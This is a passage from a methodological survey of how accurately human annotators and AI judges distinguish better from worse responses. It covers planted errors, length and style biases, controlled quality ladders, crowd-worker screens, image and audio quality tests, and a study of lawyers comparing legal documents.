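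Each column, read downwards, is a rough accuracy curve with three points. All four groups were close to guessing when the flawed answer had one minor error. As the errors got worse, the experts and the AI judges improved steeply, while the crowd workers hardly improved. The major errors weren't subtle. For example, the flawed answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

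The crowd workers did respond to length. They rated the long answer with several major errors at 1025 and the short correct answer at 970, which gives the flawed answer an expected score of 58% against the correct one. The experts reversed this order, rating the long flawed answer at 892 and the short correct one at 1029. Halving a correct answer's length lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, nearly twice as much as several major errors did. Some preference for longer answers is reasonable because they can contain more useful advice, but that preference is hard to justify when the advice is wrong.

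In a second round, Wu and Aji asked separately which answer was more accurate, more helpful and better written. This helps to show whether the crowd workers had missed the errors or had noticed them and chosen the longer answer anyway. For accuracy, the workers rated short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct answers, at 955 and 963. They had apparently missed most of the errors, or weren't willing to call them errors without checking.

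The percentages in the table only estimate accuracy, because the Elo system counts a tie as half a win. The human judges declared more ties than the AI judges did. For example, 73 wins, 20 ties and 7 losses in 100 comparisons would give an expected score of 83%, but an accuracy of 91% if the ties were excluded.

The expert figures also rest on very few comparisons. The 12 versions form 66 pairs, so 200 comparisons give about three per pair. The 83% therefore depends mostly on how the two versions did against the other ten, and on the Bradley-Terry assumption that one scale fits them all. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 80 points for the difference between two expert ratings. The 270-point gap is safely larger than chance would produce, but the experts' 137-point preference for the short correct answer is less certain. The experts' gaps may also be too small, because every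 rating starts at about 1000 and can move by at most 32 points per comparison, and about 33 comparisons per version may not be enough for the ratings to spread out fully.

The crowd ratings also contain an oddity, even though they draw on 880 comparisons per version. Among the short answers, the one with a minor error scored 1002, 32 points above the correct one. A gap of that size can evidently arise from chance or from differences in how GPT-4 wrote the answers.

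That points to a weakness in how the pairs were built. GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch instead of copying the correct answer and changing a detail, so the versions differ in more than their errors. For example, the correct answer about stress recommends friends, family and professional help, while the version with minor errors leaves these out and suggests tennis and marathons. Crowd workers may have preferred one set of suggestions for reasons unrelated to factual errors.

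### Crossing errors with length and polish

A stronger design varies the error and the style separately, so that the longer or more polished response is the better one in some pairs (*congruent*) and the worse one in others (*incongruent*). If annotators do well on congruent pairs and badly on incongruent ones, they are relying at least partly on style.

Li and colleagues applied this idea to seven AI judges, with no human annotators. They began with 2,092 questions that had known answers, from medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded short answers into explanations of a few sentences and wrote a flawed counterpart with a single planted error. Each of the four error types accounts for 523 pairs:

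- a factual fabrication, such as an invented mechanism or statistic
- a logical reversal, such as cause and effect swapped
- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one
- an omission of an essential condition, such as an exception in the law.

The researchers wanted errors that were hard to spot, so GPT-4o also scored each one for subtlety from 1 to 5. If an error scored below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. 431 errors (20.6%) never reached 4, and more than half of those were omissions. The researchers kept these pairs after checking by hand that the errors were present, and found that leaving them out changed no result by more than 2.4 percentage points. The subtlety scores rate how hard an error is to see, not its severity, which is how much worse it makes the response. They predicted the judges' difficulties only weakly, with a rank correlation of about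 0.12 in absolute value.

Each pair had a plain version and a version polished into a more formal and authoritative tone. In a third version, GPT-4o made the pair incongruent by padding the flawed response to about twice its length without correcting the error. The table gives results for all 2,092 questions. In the last two columns, a judge gets credit only for choosing the sound response in both versions of the pair.

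| AI judge | Factual errors, plain | Omissions, plain | Right on both plain and polished | Right on both plain and padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 86% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 95% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 94% | 90% | 62% |
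| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 95% | 83% | 51% |

Padding lowered GPT-4o's accuracy far more than polish did. It chose correctly on both the plain and polished versions of 90% of the questions, so it was right on at least 90% of the plain versions. But it chose correctly on both the plain and padded versions of only 62%, so on at least 28% of the questions it was right on the plain version and wrong once the flawed response was padded. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives a minimum of less than 1%.

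Most accuracies on plain pairs are close to 100%. All seven judges scored between 94% and 99% on overclaims, and between 88% and 99% on logical reversals. Scores this high make the set poorly suited to measuring an accuracy curve, because a small sampling error in the percentage becomes a large error in the estimated gap. For example, under the Bradley-Terry formula, accuracies of 97% and 99% correspond to gaps of 3.5 and 4.6 logits. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would probably score even closer to 100%.

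Li and colleagues therefore made two harder subsets. The first contains the 245 questions that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. This widens the differences between the judges' scores, but it makes their accuracy look worse than it is, because their own mistakes determined which questions went in. The researchers also used only results from the original order, in which the sound response always came first, so the subset omits questions that judges got wrong only when the sound response came second.

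The second subset avoids this circularity. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the sound response and one or two correct statements to the flawed one, while keeping the planted error. This worked for 139 of about 288 pairs. The seven judges' overall accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 30 omission pairs, five of them scored between 33% and 38%.

On omissions, Llama-3.3-70B did best, at 57%, and GPT-4o-mini came second, at 52%, although both were among the three weakest judges overall. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge detects omissions. That seems right, but with 30 pairs, neither score can be distinguished from chance. These two judges may have been guessing while the others preferred the flawed response. The others may even have had some reason to prefer it, since the hardening deliberately narrowed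 the quality gap. A response that lacks one condition but has two extra correct facts could be better than a complete response with a new flaw, and then the reference label would be wrong.

The full set gives firmer evidence of a weakness in at least one judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most accurate on factual errors and least accurate on omissions, where it judged 86% of 523 pairs correctly.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the model that plants the errors. For 200 of the questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed responses from the same prompts. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones (3.88 versus 3.82), but every judge did worse on every type of error. The average drop was 17.8 points, and drops on factual errors ranged from 22 to 40 points. The ranking of the judges stayed the same on factual errors and nearly the same on logical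 reversals and overclaims, but not on omissions.

This replication matters for accuracy curves because the accuracy levels on a curve from planted errors depend on who planted them, and a subtlety score doesn't correct for that. Such a curve can still show which of two annotators is better at catching a given type of error. Naturally occurring errors may also differ from planted ones, as naturally found bugs in code can differ from inserted ones.

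### Severity grades and error types

Severity grades are *ordinal*, meaning they rank errors but don't measure the distances between them. In Wu and Aji's study, going from no error to one minor error lowered an answer's score among experts by 25 points. Going from one minor error to several lowered it by another 113, and going from minor to major errors lowered it by 132. Among crowd workers, the same three steps lowered the score by 17, 42 and 7 points. If a researcher numbered the grades 0 to 3 and fitted a straight line to the results, the slope would depend on that arbitrary numbering. It's safer to report accuracy separately for each grade.

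The Elo ratings do give distances between answers, but these come from the judges' choices, so they measure how much worse an answer seemed. An error that no judge notices doesn't lower an answer's rating, however dangerous it may be.

Even the order of severity levels can be disputed. The nine-level scale in *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how serious language models' errors are, puts a small invented detail half a point above a response built around a wrong central claim. Many readers would reverse that order. In a pilot study with human ratings, only six of the nine levels could be reliably told apart.

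Error type can affect accuracy more than severity does. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, and tested eight designs that varied the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of times they asked. Counting ties as half right, accuracy was between 79% and 94% when the error was an added or altered statement, and between 50% and 63% when it was an omission. In the design that did best on omissions, accuracy was 68% on critical omissions, 57% on peripheral ones, and 94% on additions and alterations. Accuracy in that design therefore differed by about 30 points between error types, and by about 11 points between critical and peripheral omissions.

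An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so the judge has to know what should be there and look for it. Fox and colleagues got better results when they had a model list the facts in the transcript first, then check the note for each one. People may not share models' difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used a different task and different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

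An error's type is also easily confounded with its severity. When Ghafouri's AI judges could see the full record of a run, they discriminated better on errors in the top severity grade than on the rest. But nine of the 12 errors in that grade were wrong doses, which the judges generally caught well. They did much worse on values the agent had misreported, which were mostly in lower grades. To measure the effect of severity, an experimenter needs errors of the same type at several grades.

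People and AI judges can also weigh error types differently. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated the quality of descriptions with the wrong gender about 28 points lower than those with the wrong age, and descriptions with the wrong colour about 20 points lower. GPT-4o took off only 9 points for gender and made no clear distinction between colour and age. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 rated factually correct answers with bad grammar below answers with several major factual errors, at 771 against 861. Human experts rated the factually correct answers higher, at 1108 against 892.

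A severity scale that suits one kind of judge may therefore rank faults in the wrong order for another. Making the whole response worse by planting several faults at once would average out some of these differences, but it would hide which fault the judge reacted to.

### Equal content, different style

Experimenters can measure a preference for style directly by leaving out the error. They take one sound response, rewrite it in a different style with the same content, and ask annotators to choose between the two. Since the quality gap is meant to be zero, there is no reference label against which to measure accuracy. Experimenters instead report the share of judgments that favour each style, averaged over both presentation orders. This share should be about 50% if annotators have no style bias.

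The result can go into the Bradley-Terry formula as a bonus b for the favoured style:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + b · s)))

Here s is 1 if the better response has the favoured style, −1 if the worse one has it, and 0 if they match. Suppose that annotators pick the polished version of identical content 65% of the time. Then b is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62 logits. For a planted error that creates a gap of 1 logit, the formula predicts the following:

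| Pair | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both responses in the same style | 73% |
| Sound response polished, flawed one plain (congruent) | 83% |
| Sound response plain, flawed one polished (incongruent) | 59% |

If b is larger than the gap, accuracy on incongruent pairs falls below 50%. A preference for length could produce results like those in Yang and colleagues' study, where lawyers chose the longer but lower-level document more often than not.

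Format, like length, is worth testing in this way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured certain formats, including lists, links, bold text and emojis. They also found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias.

Changing style without changing quality is difficult. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and padding wastes the reader's time, so annotators may have good reasons to prefer one style. Asking them which response is more accurate, instead of which is better, removes some of this ambiguity. Tone is harder to deal with. Li and colleagues meant their polished versions to sound more authoritative without changing any facts, but one of their four planted error types makes a cautious statement sound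 certain, so a rewrite that went slightly too far would add an error of that type.

The formula also assumes that style adds the same bonus at every gap, which may be wrong if style affects whether people notice errors. Hosking and colleagues had language models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, and compared the errors crowd workers marked with those the researchers found themselves in a sample of the responses. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the tone was assertive. This effect can't be measured with pairs that contain no errors, since annotators might show no preference between a cautious and an assertive version of a sound answer and still overlook a dangerous mistake in an assertive one.

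## Building quality ladders by controlled degradation

Planting an error in a sound response gives an experimenter one pair to compare, while a quality ladder lets them pair any two rungs. Five rungs make ten pairs: four are one rung apart, three are two apart, two are three apart, and one is four apart. Plotting accuracy against how many rungs apart the responses are gives a rough accuracy curve, even when the quality gap between adjacent rungs is unknown.

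Only the top and bottom rungs form a pair with the widest distance, while pairs one rung apart come from every part of the ladder. If people find two good responses harder to tell apart than two bad ones, accuracy will depend on a pair's position on the ladder as well as on how far apart its rungs are. Experimenters can check for this by comparing accuracy on one-rung pairs at the top with accuracy on those at the bottom.

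### Ways to make the rungs

| Method | Is the lower rung really worse? | Control over step size | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing or deleting words | Nearly always | Number of words | Fluency |
| Compression or noise, for images and sound | Yes | Almost continuous | Kind of distortion |
| Leaving out required content | Yes, on the listed requirements | One requirement at a time | Length |
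| Weaker models | On average | Limited to the models available | Style, format and length |
| Prompts that ask for lower quality | On average | Wording of the prompt | Length and style |

The degradation methods that make the quality order of responses most certain tend to produce the least realistic errors. Language models rarely insert a stray phrase from another text into the middle of a sentence, so annotators who catch that error may still miss the errors that models do make.

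Weaker models make realistic mistakes, but they sometimes write the better response. If that happens in 10% of pairs, an annotator who is always right will score only 90%, however wide the gap. The shortfall would look like a lapse rate of 20%, because half of careless judgments are correct by chance. Prompts that ask for lower quality carry the same risk.

Experimenters can also build a ladder upwards. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) took ten tasks with five requirements each and made each rung meet one more requirement than the rung below. They tested three AI judges in both presentation orders and counted ties as misses. They also included 60 pairs in which two differently worded responses met the same requirements, so the distance between them was zero.

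| AI judge | Accuracy one rung apart | Accuracy five rungs apart | Chose a winner at zero distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 26% |

The last column helps to interpret the first. In 58 of the 60 zero-distance pairs, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders. Its 61% may therefore be due more to position bias than to difficulty detecting missing requirements. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, it stopped choosing winners at zero distance, but its accuracy one rung apart fell from 94% to 50% because it declared more ties. The stricter prompt may have made the judge more cautious without making it any worse at detecting differences, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

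### One large degradation as a screen

The most common use of controlled degradation has only two quality levels, intact and damaged. It comes from *direct assessment*, in which people rate one text at a time on a 100-point slider instead of comparing two. Researchers who hire anonymous workers online hide damaged texts among the real ones to check which workers are reading.

Graham, Awad and Smeaton (2017), in *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment*, did this with one-sentence captions for six-second videos. Their program damages a caption as follows:

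1. Take a caption that a person wrote.
2. Look up how many words to replace, given the caption's length.
3. Pick a run of that many words at random from the middle of the caption.
4. Put in a run of words from another video's caption.

| Words in the caption | Words replaced | Share of the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2–5 | 2 | 40–100% |
| 6–8 | 3 | 38–50% |
| 9–15 | 4 | 27–44% |
| 16–20 | 5 | 25–31% |
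| More than 20 | A quarter, rounded down | 22–25% |

For example, "A toddler crawls across the carpet and a dog copies the way it moves" has 14 words, so the program replaces four. The result might be "A toddler crawls across the carpet and a man playing a guitar it moves". The inserted words are fluent on their own, so a worker has to read the whole caption to notice the damage. The step size varies because short captions lose a larger share of their words, as the last column of the table shows.

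Each worker rated 100 captions, including at least ten intact ones and their ten damaged copies. Graham and colleagues then ran a paired significance test on each worker's scores and kept those who rated the damaged captions lower (p < 0.05). Of 90 workers, 72 (80%) passed, and none of them gave significantly different scores to repeats of the same caption. *QAScore* (2022) describes the same screen for computer-generated questions, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed.

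Whether workers pass such a screen depends on how many pairs they rate as well as on how well they rate them. Suppose a simpler test counts only how often a worker scores the damaged caption lower. With ten pairs, the worker must get nine right to reach p < 0.05, so someone who is right 75% of the time passes on only 24% of attempts. With 40 pairs, 26 right answers are enough, and the same person passes about 95% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the score differences will usually be more sensitive, but the pass rate will still depend on the number of pairs.

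Far fewer workers passed in a recent study of translation. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), online workers rated English translations of German texts against a reference translation. One group read the translations, and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. For each worker, the researchers tested whether the score difference between a translation and its damaged copy was larger than the difference between two ratings of the same translation. Of the 225 reading workers, 42 (19%) passed, as did 48 of the 242 listening workers (20%).

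Most of the others probably weren't trying. Ul Haq and colleagues accepted the work of only 47 readers and 52 listeners, after examining each worker's scores and looking for signs of low effort, such as very short completion times, a slider that never moved, or identical ratings. Nearly everyone whose work they accepted also passed the significance test. The pass rates of 80% and 20% therefore reflect who signed up more than how hard it is to notice a damaged sentence.

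Screens that check whether raters are consistent catch different people from screens that check whether they can tell good responses from bad ones. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) gave raters one good and one bad translation in every batch, and repeated both. It found 84 raters who did not reliably score the good translations above the bad ones, but only 8 who scored repeated items inconsistently. Part of the difference comes from the statistics. Raters pass the first test if their scores for good and bad translations differ significantly, and fail the second if their scores for repeated items do, so a rater who has seen few control items will usually fail the first and pass the second.

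### Why one step does not trace a curve

Testing annotators with one large degradation measures their accuracy at only one gap, which is so wide that careful annotators are nearly always right. Suppose the damaged text is 6 logits worse than the original, and one annotator's impressions are twice as noisy as another's. Under the formula that Khorasani and colleagues used, which divides the gap by the noise, the two annotators are right 99.8% and 95.3% of the time. If each judges ten pairs, both will usually pass the screen. But on a pair only 1 logit apart, their accuracies are 73% and 62%, a difference that no one could have predicted from the screen.

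The translation study contains a hint of this. The workers who passed gave their lowest average scores to a professional human translation, below every machine translation, whether they read or listened. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that the workers struggled to tell human from machine translation, and cite earlier evidence that such workers prefer literal wording. The task may also have contributed, because workers had to rate how well each translation matched the meaning of a reference, and a good but freely worded human translation can look unlike the reference.

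Experimenters could use the same program to build a ladder by replacing one word, then two, then four, then eight. Each version would need to keep all the replacements from the previous one. Otherwise, a version with one replacement that reverses the meaning of a sentence could be worse than a version with four that change only minor details.

### Finer ladders for images

Image compression researchers have the finest ladders because they can set the amount of compression almost continuously. *Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025) used five photographs, each compressed with four programs at five levels, so each ladder had six rungs, counting the original. In four laboratories, 151 people made 34,560 judgments about which of two versions was more distorted, with "not sure" as an allowed answer.

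In the plain comparisons, people could switch between each version and the original. In the "boosted" comparisons, the researchers doubled the size of the images and alternated each with the original ten times a second, which made the distortions flicker. The reference label comes from the amount of compression, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The table covers pairs compressed with the same program.

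| Rungs apart | Plain: correct | Plain: not sure | Plain: wrong | Boosted: correct | Boosted: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 22.8% | 5.2% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 94.2% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 0.1% |

This is a complete accuracy curve for human judges, from differences they can barely see to differences almost everyone sees. People also judged faster as the gap grew, averaging 10.8 seconds for plain comparisons one rung apart and 5.9 seconds for those five apart. They were seldom wrong even at one rung, because they could answer "not sure". If each "not sure" counts as half right, accuracy one rung apart is 74%.

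To put the rungs on a scale, image researchers use the *just-noticeable difference*, or JND. By the usual convention, two versions are 1 JND apart when people who must choose pick the better one 75% of the time. The scale rests on the simplest form of Thurstone's law, known as Case V, in which every version has the same dispersion and the fluctuations are uncorrelated. Accuracy at a gap of d JNDs is then

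P(correct) = Φ(0.674 · d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. The formula gives 75% at 1 JND, 91% at 2 and 98% at 3.

Jenadeleh and colleagues first chose the compression levels by eye, aiming for roughly even steps up to 3 JNDs. They then estimated the real distances from the judgments. For each photograph and program, they assumed that perceived distortion falls exponentially as the file grows:

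d(r) = α · e^(−βr)

Here r is the number of bits per pixel, and α and β are constants that the researchers chose to make the observed judgments as probable as possible. A second function converted plain distortion into boosted distortion, so they could use both kinds of comparison to build the same scale. At 1 JND, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.27 JND wide on average. Some ladders turned out to reach 5 JNDs rather than 3, so the steps that the researchers had chosen by eye were bigger in some ladders than in others.

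The drawback of boosting is that people don't normally look at photographs that flicker, so the researchers needed the plain comparisons to tie the scale to ordinary viewing. Highlighting the differences between two texts would have the same drawback. A JND measures how visible a difference is, which for a picture is close to how much it matters. In text, a difference can matter a lot even if few readers notice it, as with a wrong dose.

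### Anchors and the range of quality

Judgments can also depend on what else people have seen in the session. Listening tests make this easy to study because many include an *anchor*, a deliberately poor version of the recording that gives listeners a fixed point on the scale. In a MUSHRA test, a standard method for judging sound quality, listeners compare several versions with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and at least one anchor.

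In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) tested four good speech codecs (programs that compress speech) with two anchors. One was speech compressed to 6 kilobits per second, and the other was a better-sounding version at 9. With the better anchor, the codecs' scores fell and the differences among three of them grew, but the difference between the two best codecs shrank, possibly because the original now stood out so sharply from both. Lechler and Balić recommend choosing an anchor and a reference that closely bracket the expected quality.

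They also tried a variant in which listeners rated one codec at a time against the same anchor and original. With the poor anchor, the codec Stablecodec scored below another, ESC, in both the first test and a repeat. With the better anchor, it scored above ESC. They suspect the poor anchor's particular distortions caused the reversal but couldn't fully explain it. The choice of anchor can evidently change the order of two close versions as well as the distance between them.

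Other listening tests found similar effects, though not consistently. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), a study of synthetic speech in Hindi and Tamil, reports that a high-quality anchor led raters to score other systems lower, while a very poor one seemed to have no effect. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group of listeners scored muffled recordings much lower when the recordings served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The researchers attribute this to the training, which had mentioned "anchors".

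*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) compares listeners' scales to a "rubber ruler" because people stretch the available scores over whatever range of quality they hear. It describes a test in which a significant difference between two older systems disappeared once better systems were added. Picking the better of two responses involves no such scale, but choosing between "slightly better" and "much better" does, so the strengths annotators report in a session full of wide gaps may not match those they report in a session of near ties.

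### Three prompted levels of legal writing

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues used prompts to produce legal documents at three quality levels, since a legal memo can't be compressed to a chosen quality. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client, from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every document. The prompt set all six listed qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 documents per task at each level, so two lawyers rarely compared the same pair.

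Yang and colleagues deliberately chose a ladder whose levels were hard to tell apart. They had tried several ways of varying quality, including models of different sizes and different amounts of computation for reasoning. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed these and judged that the differences produced by prompting realistically reflected the variation in associates' work. In a trial, GPT-5.4 as a judge preferred the excellent document to the good one 69% of the time, and the good one to the intermediate one 67% of the time. With some other methods the rate reached 90%. The researchers rejected those methods because they wanted to compare two ways of collecting judgments, and a difference between the two would be hard to see if almost every judgment was correct.

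They then recruited 51 lawyers, 11 from two large American firms and 40 through Snorkel AI, a data company. The lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of ten. For half of their tasks they scored each document against a checklist of criteria, and for the other half they compared all three pairs and had to choose a winner each time. The comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, which suggests the lawyers skimmed a good deal.

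Across the 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.2 to 71.5). Two lawyers judging the same task and levels chose the same level 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the 55.7% given by the formula for independent annotators (0.669² + 0.331²).

For adjacent levels, the researchers report how many of the 30 tasks came out in the intended order after they had pooled everyone's choices.

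| Tasks in the intended order, out of 30 | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 28 | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 (AI judge) | 26 | 17 | 21 |

The lawyers' 28 out of 30 is a pooled result, with about 17 judgments per task in each cell, so it doesn't mean that individual lawyers were right 93% of the time. A majority of 17 independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled figures show that the ladder's order is sound for most tasks, but not that individual lawyers could see it easily.

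GPT-5.4 did no better on documents two levels apart than on adjacent ones. Its individual choices followed the intended order 59.9% of the time, less often than in the trial. The trial used a different prompt, in which the researchers cast the model as a senior lawyer and told it not to reward verbosity in itself. A ladder that has the right difficulty for an AI judge under one prompt may therefore be too easy or too hard under another.

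Other AI judges did much better, at 89% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5. A judge was counted as correct when it chose the document whose prompt asked for the higher quality level, and always choosing the longer document would have scored 99.3%. Both judges also come from the same family as the model that wrote the documents, which may have helped them recognise what that model writes when asked for "excellent" work.

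A ladder that raises all six qualities together is less mixed than real legal work, where a brief may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues therefore had pairs of documents written with mixed levels, so that the six settings averaged one level higher in one document than in the other. GPT-5.4 chose the document with the higher average in 58% of 1,500 pairs. No lawyers judged these mixed documents.

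### Testing the effect of length

Higher-quality documents were also longer. Excellent documents were typically 1.38 times as long as good ones, and good ones 1.41 times as long as intermediate ones. If lawyers simply liked more text, they should have preferred the longer document most strongly where the difference in length was greatest. Yang and colleagues split the comparisons into four equal groups to test this.

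| Difference in length, in words | Lawyers chose the higher-level document |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

There is no clear trend (p = 0.21). This is a little surprising, because the bottom row probably contains more pairs two levels apart, which should have been easier. The researchers suggest that lawyers may respond to which document is longer more than to how much longer it is. This table can't test that, because the better document was almost always the longer one.

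The 300 follow-up comparisons could test it, because they reversed the difference in pairs that the 12 returning lawyers had already judged. The excellent document stayed as it was, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new lower-level document with a target length of

T = 2 · w_E − w_B

where w_E is the length of the excellent document and w_B is that of the original lower-level one. The new document was to exceed the excellent one by as many words as the old one had fallen short. With 2,000 words for the excellent document and 1,000 for the intermediate one, which is a typical ratio, the target is 3,000. The researchers kept the first complete document that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent one.

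The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of these 300 comparisons. They now chose it in 43.7%, a fall of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). To divide the original preference between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is the advantage from the documents' other differences. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. Q is their average minus 50%, or 7.0 points. So about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if neither document were longer.

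| | Excellent against intermediate | Excellent against good |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with length (L) | 15.8 points | 9.6 points |
| Everything else (Q) | 8.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Predicted accuracy at equal length | 58.6% | 54.6% |

The 66% estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of the advantage that remains after accounting for length is 6% to 57%, so length could explain between 43% and 94% of the advantage. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that judgments about the same task may be similar.

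The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that Q stays the same when the lower-level document grows. It also adds and subtracts percentage points. That last choice matters little, since the same calculation in logits puts the share at 65%. (A fuller model can include length as a term of its own.)

The assumption about Q is much weaker, because the model had to triple the length of a typical intermediate document while still under an instruction to be concise. If the extra text was useful and reduced the excellent document's advantage by 10 points, length would explain 8.3 of the original 20.3 points, or 41%. If the extra text was padding that made the intermediate document worse and increased that advantage by 10 points, length would explain 18.3 points, or 90%.

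Yang and colleagues describe the 66% as associated with length but don't call it a bias, because good legal work often deals with exceptions and fine distinctions, which takes space. Their argument fits the original documents well but the lengthened ones less well, unless a model asked for intermediate quality at three times the length also adds analysis that lawyers value. A panel could settle this by checking the added passages for useful content before anyone compares the documents.

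All 300 new comparisons used a lengthened document, so they don't show how much the lawyers' choices would have shifted if they had seen an unchanged pair again. The 27-point fall is probably too large for such shifts to explain all of it. But a stronger design would include some of the original pairs and shorten some of the excellent documents instead of always lengthening the others.

### Whether the rungs are equally spaced

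The steps in quality between rungs aren't necessarily equal, though numbering the rungs 1, 2 and 3 can lead people to treat them as if they were. In the legal ladder, the length ratios between adjacent rungs were nearly equal, at 1.41 and 1.38, but the steps in quality may still have differed.

The simplest check is to compare annotators' accuracy on each pair of adjacent rungs, which should be about equal if the steps are the same size. A second check is whether the gap between the top and bottom rungs equals the sum of the gaps between adjacent rungs, as it should on a Bradley-Terry scale even if the steps are unequal. If it doesn't, no spacing of the rungs along a single line will fit the data.

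The 12 returning lawyers' original choices allow a rough version of the first check. They preferred excellent to good documents 64.2% of the time (0.58 logits) and excellent to intermediate ones 74.4% of the time (1.07 logits). If the steps are additive, the step from intermediate to good is 0.48 logits. The two steps look similar, but the standard error of the 0.48 estimate is about a quarter of a logit, so one step could easily be twice the other. GPT-5.4 put good above intermediate in 26 tasks and excellent above good in only 17, which suggests that the upper step was smaller for that judge. The spacing of a ladder can differ between people and AI judges, so researchers should check it separately for each.

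The image study has enough data for a stricter test. With half credit for "not sure", plain comparisons were 74% correct one rung apart and 83% correct two rungs apart. If every step were equal and Case V held, the two-rung figure would be about 90%. Part of the shortfall could come from occasional lapses, or from steps that vary between photographs, since averaging over wide and narrow gaps flattens the accuracy curve. Neighbouring versions may also be easier to compare than Case V predicts, because their distortions look alike and people's impressions of them fluctuate together. Thurstone's full equation represents this as the correlation r, and a higher r makes the same gap easier to see.

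If a check shows that the steps are uneven, the experimenter can move the rungs after a pilot, which is easy with compression but not with prompts. The experimenter can also estimate the distances between rungs from one group of annotators and measure accuracy with another. If there are too few judgments for either approach, it is safer to plot accuracy against the named pairs of rungs ("good against intermediate") than against the number of steps between them.

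## Re-annotating natural pairs by length and style difference

Experimenters can ask new annotators to judge natural pairs that people have already compared, instead of building their own pairs. To do this, they have to search for pairs with useful properties and pay for a reference label for each one.

### Drawing the sample

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Take an existing set of preference pairs, including the choices its annotators made (the original labels).
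2. Measure how the two responses in each pair differ in length and style.
3. Sort the pairs into strata with similar differences.
4. Draw extra pairs from the rare strata.
5. Ask experts to judge the sampled pairs, without showing them the original labels or the names of the models.
6. Weight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its share of the original set.

The second step takes little effort because a program can do it. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a platform where people vote between two models' answers, measures style with four counts: tokens (words or word fragments), headers, list items and bold passages. The ratio of the two responses' lengths is often more useful than the difference, since 100 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

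The experts' choices become the reference labels, and the experts can also rate how much better one response is than the other. The experimenter can measure the accuracy of the people who produced the data by comparing their original labels with the reference labels. The experimenter can also test new instructions or an AI judge by having new annotators or the AI label the same pairs.

The strata are best mixed at random within each session, in case annotators read less closely as they go on. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds and found that the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The tasks and the scoring forms also changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible reason.

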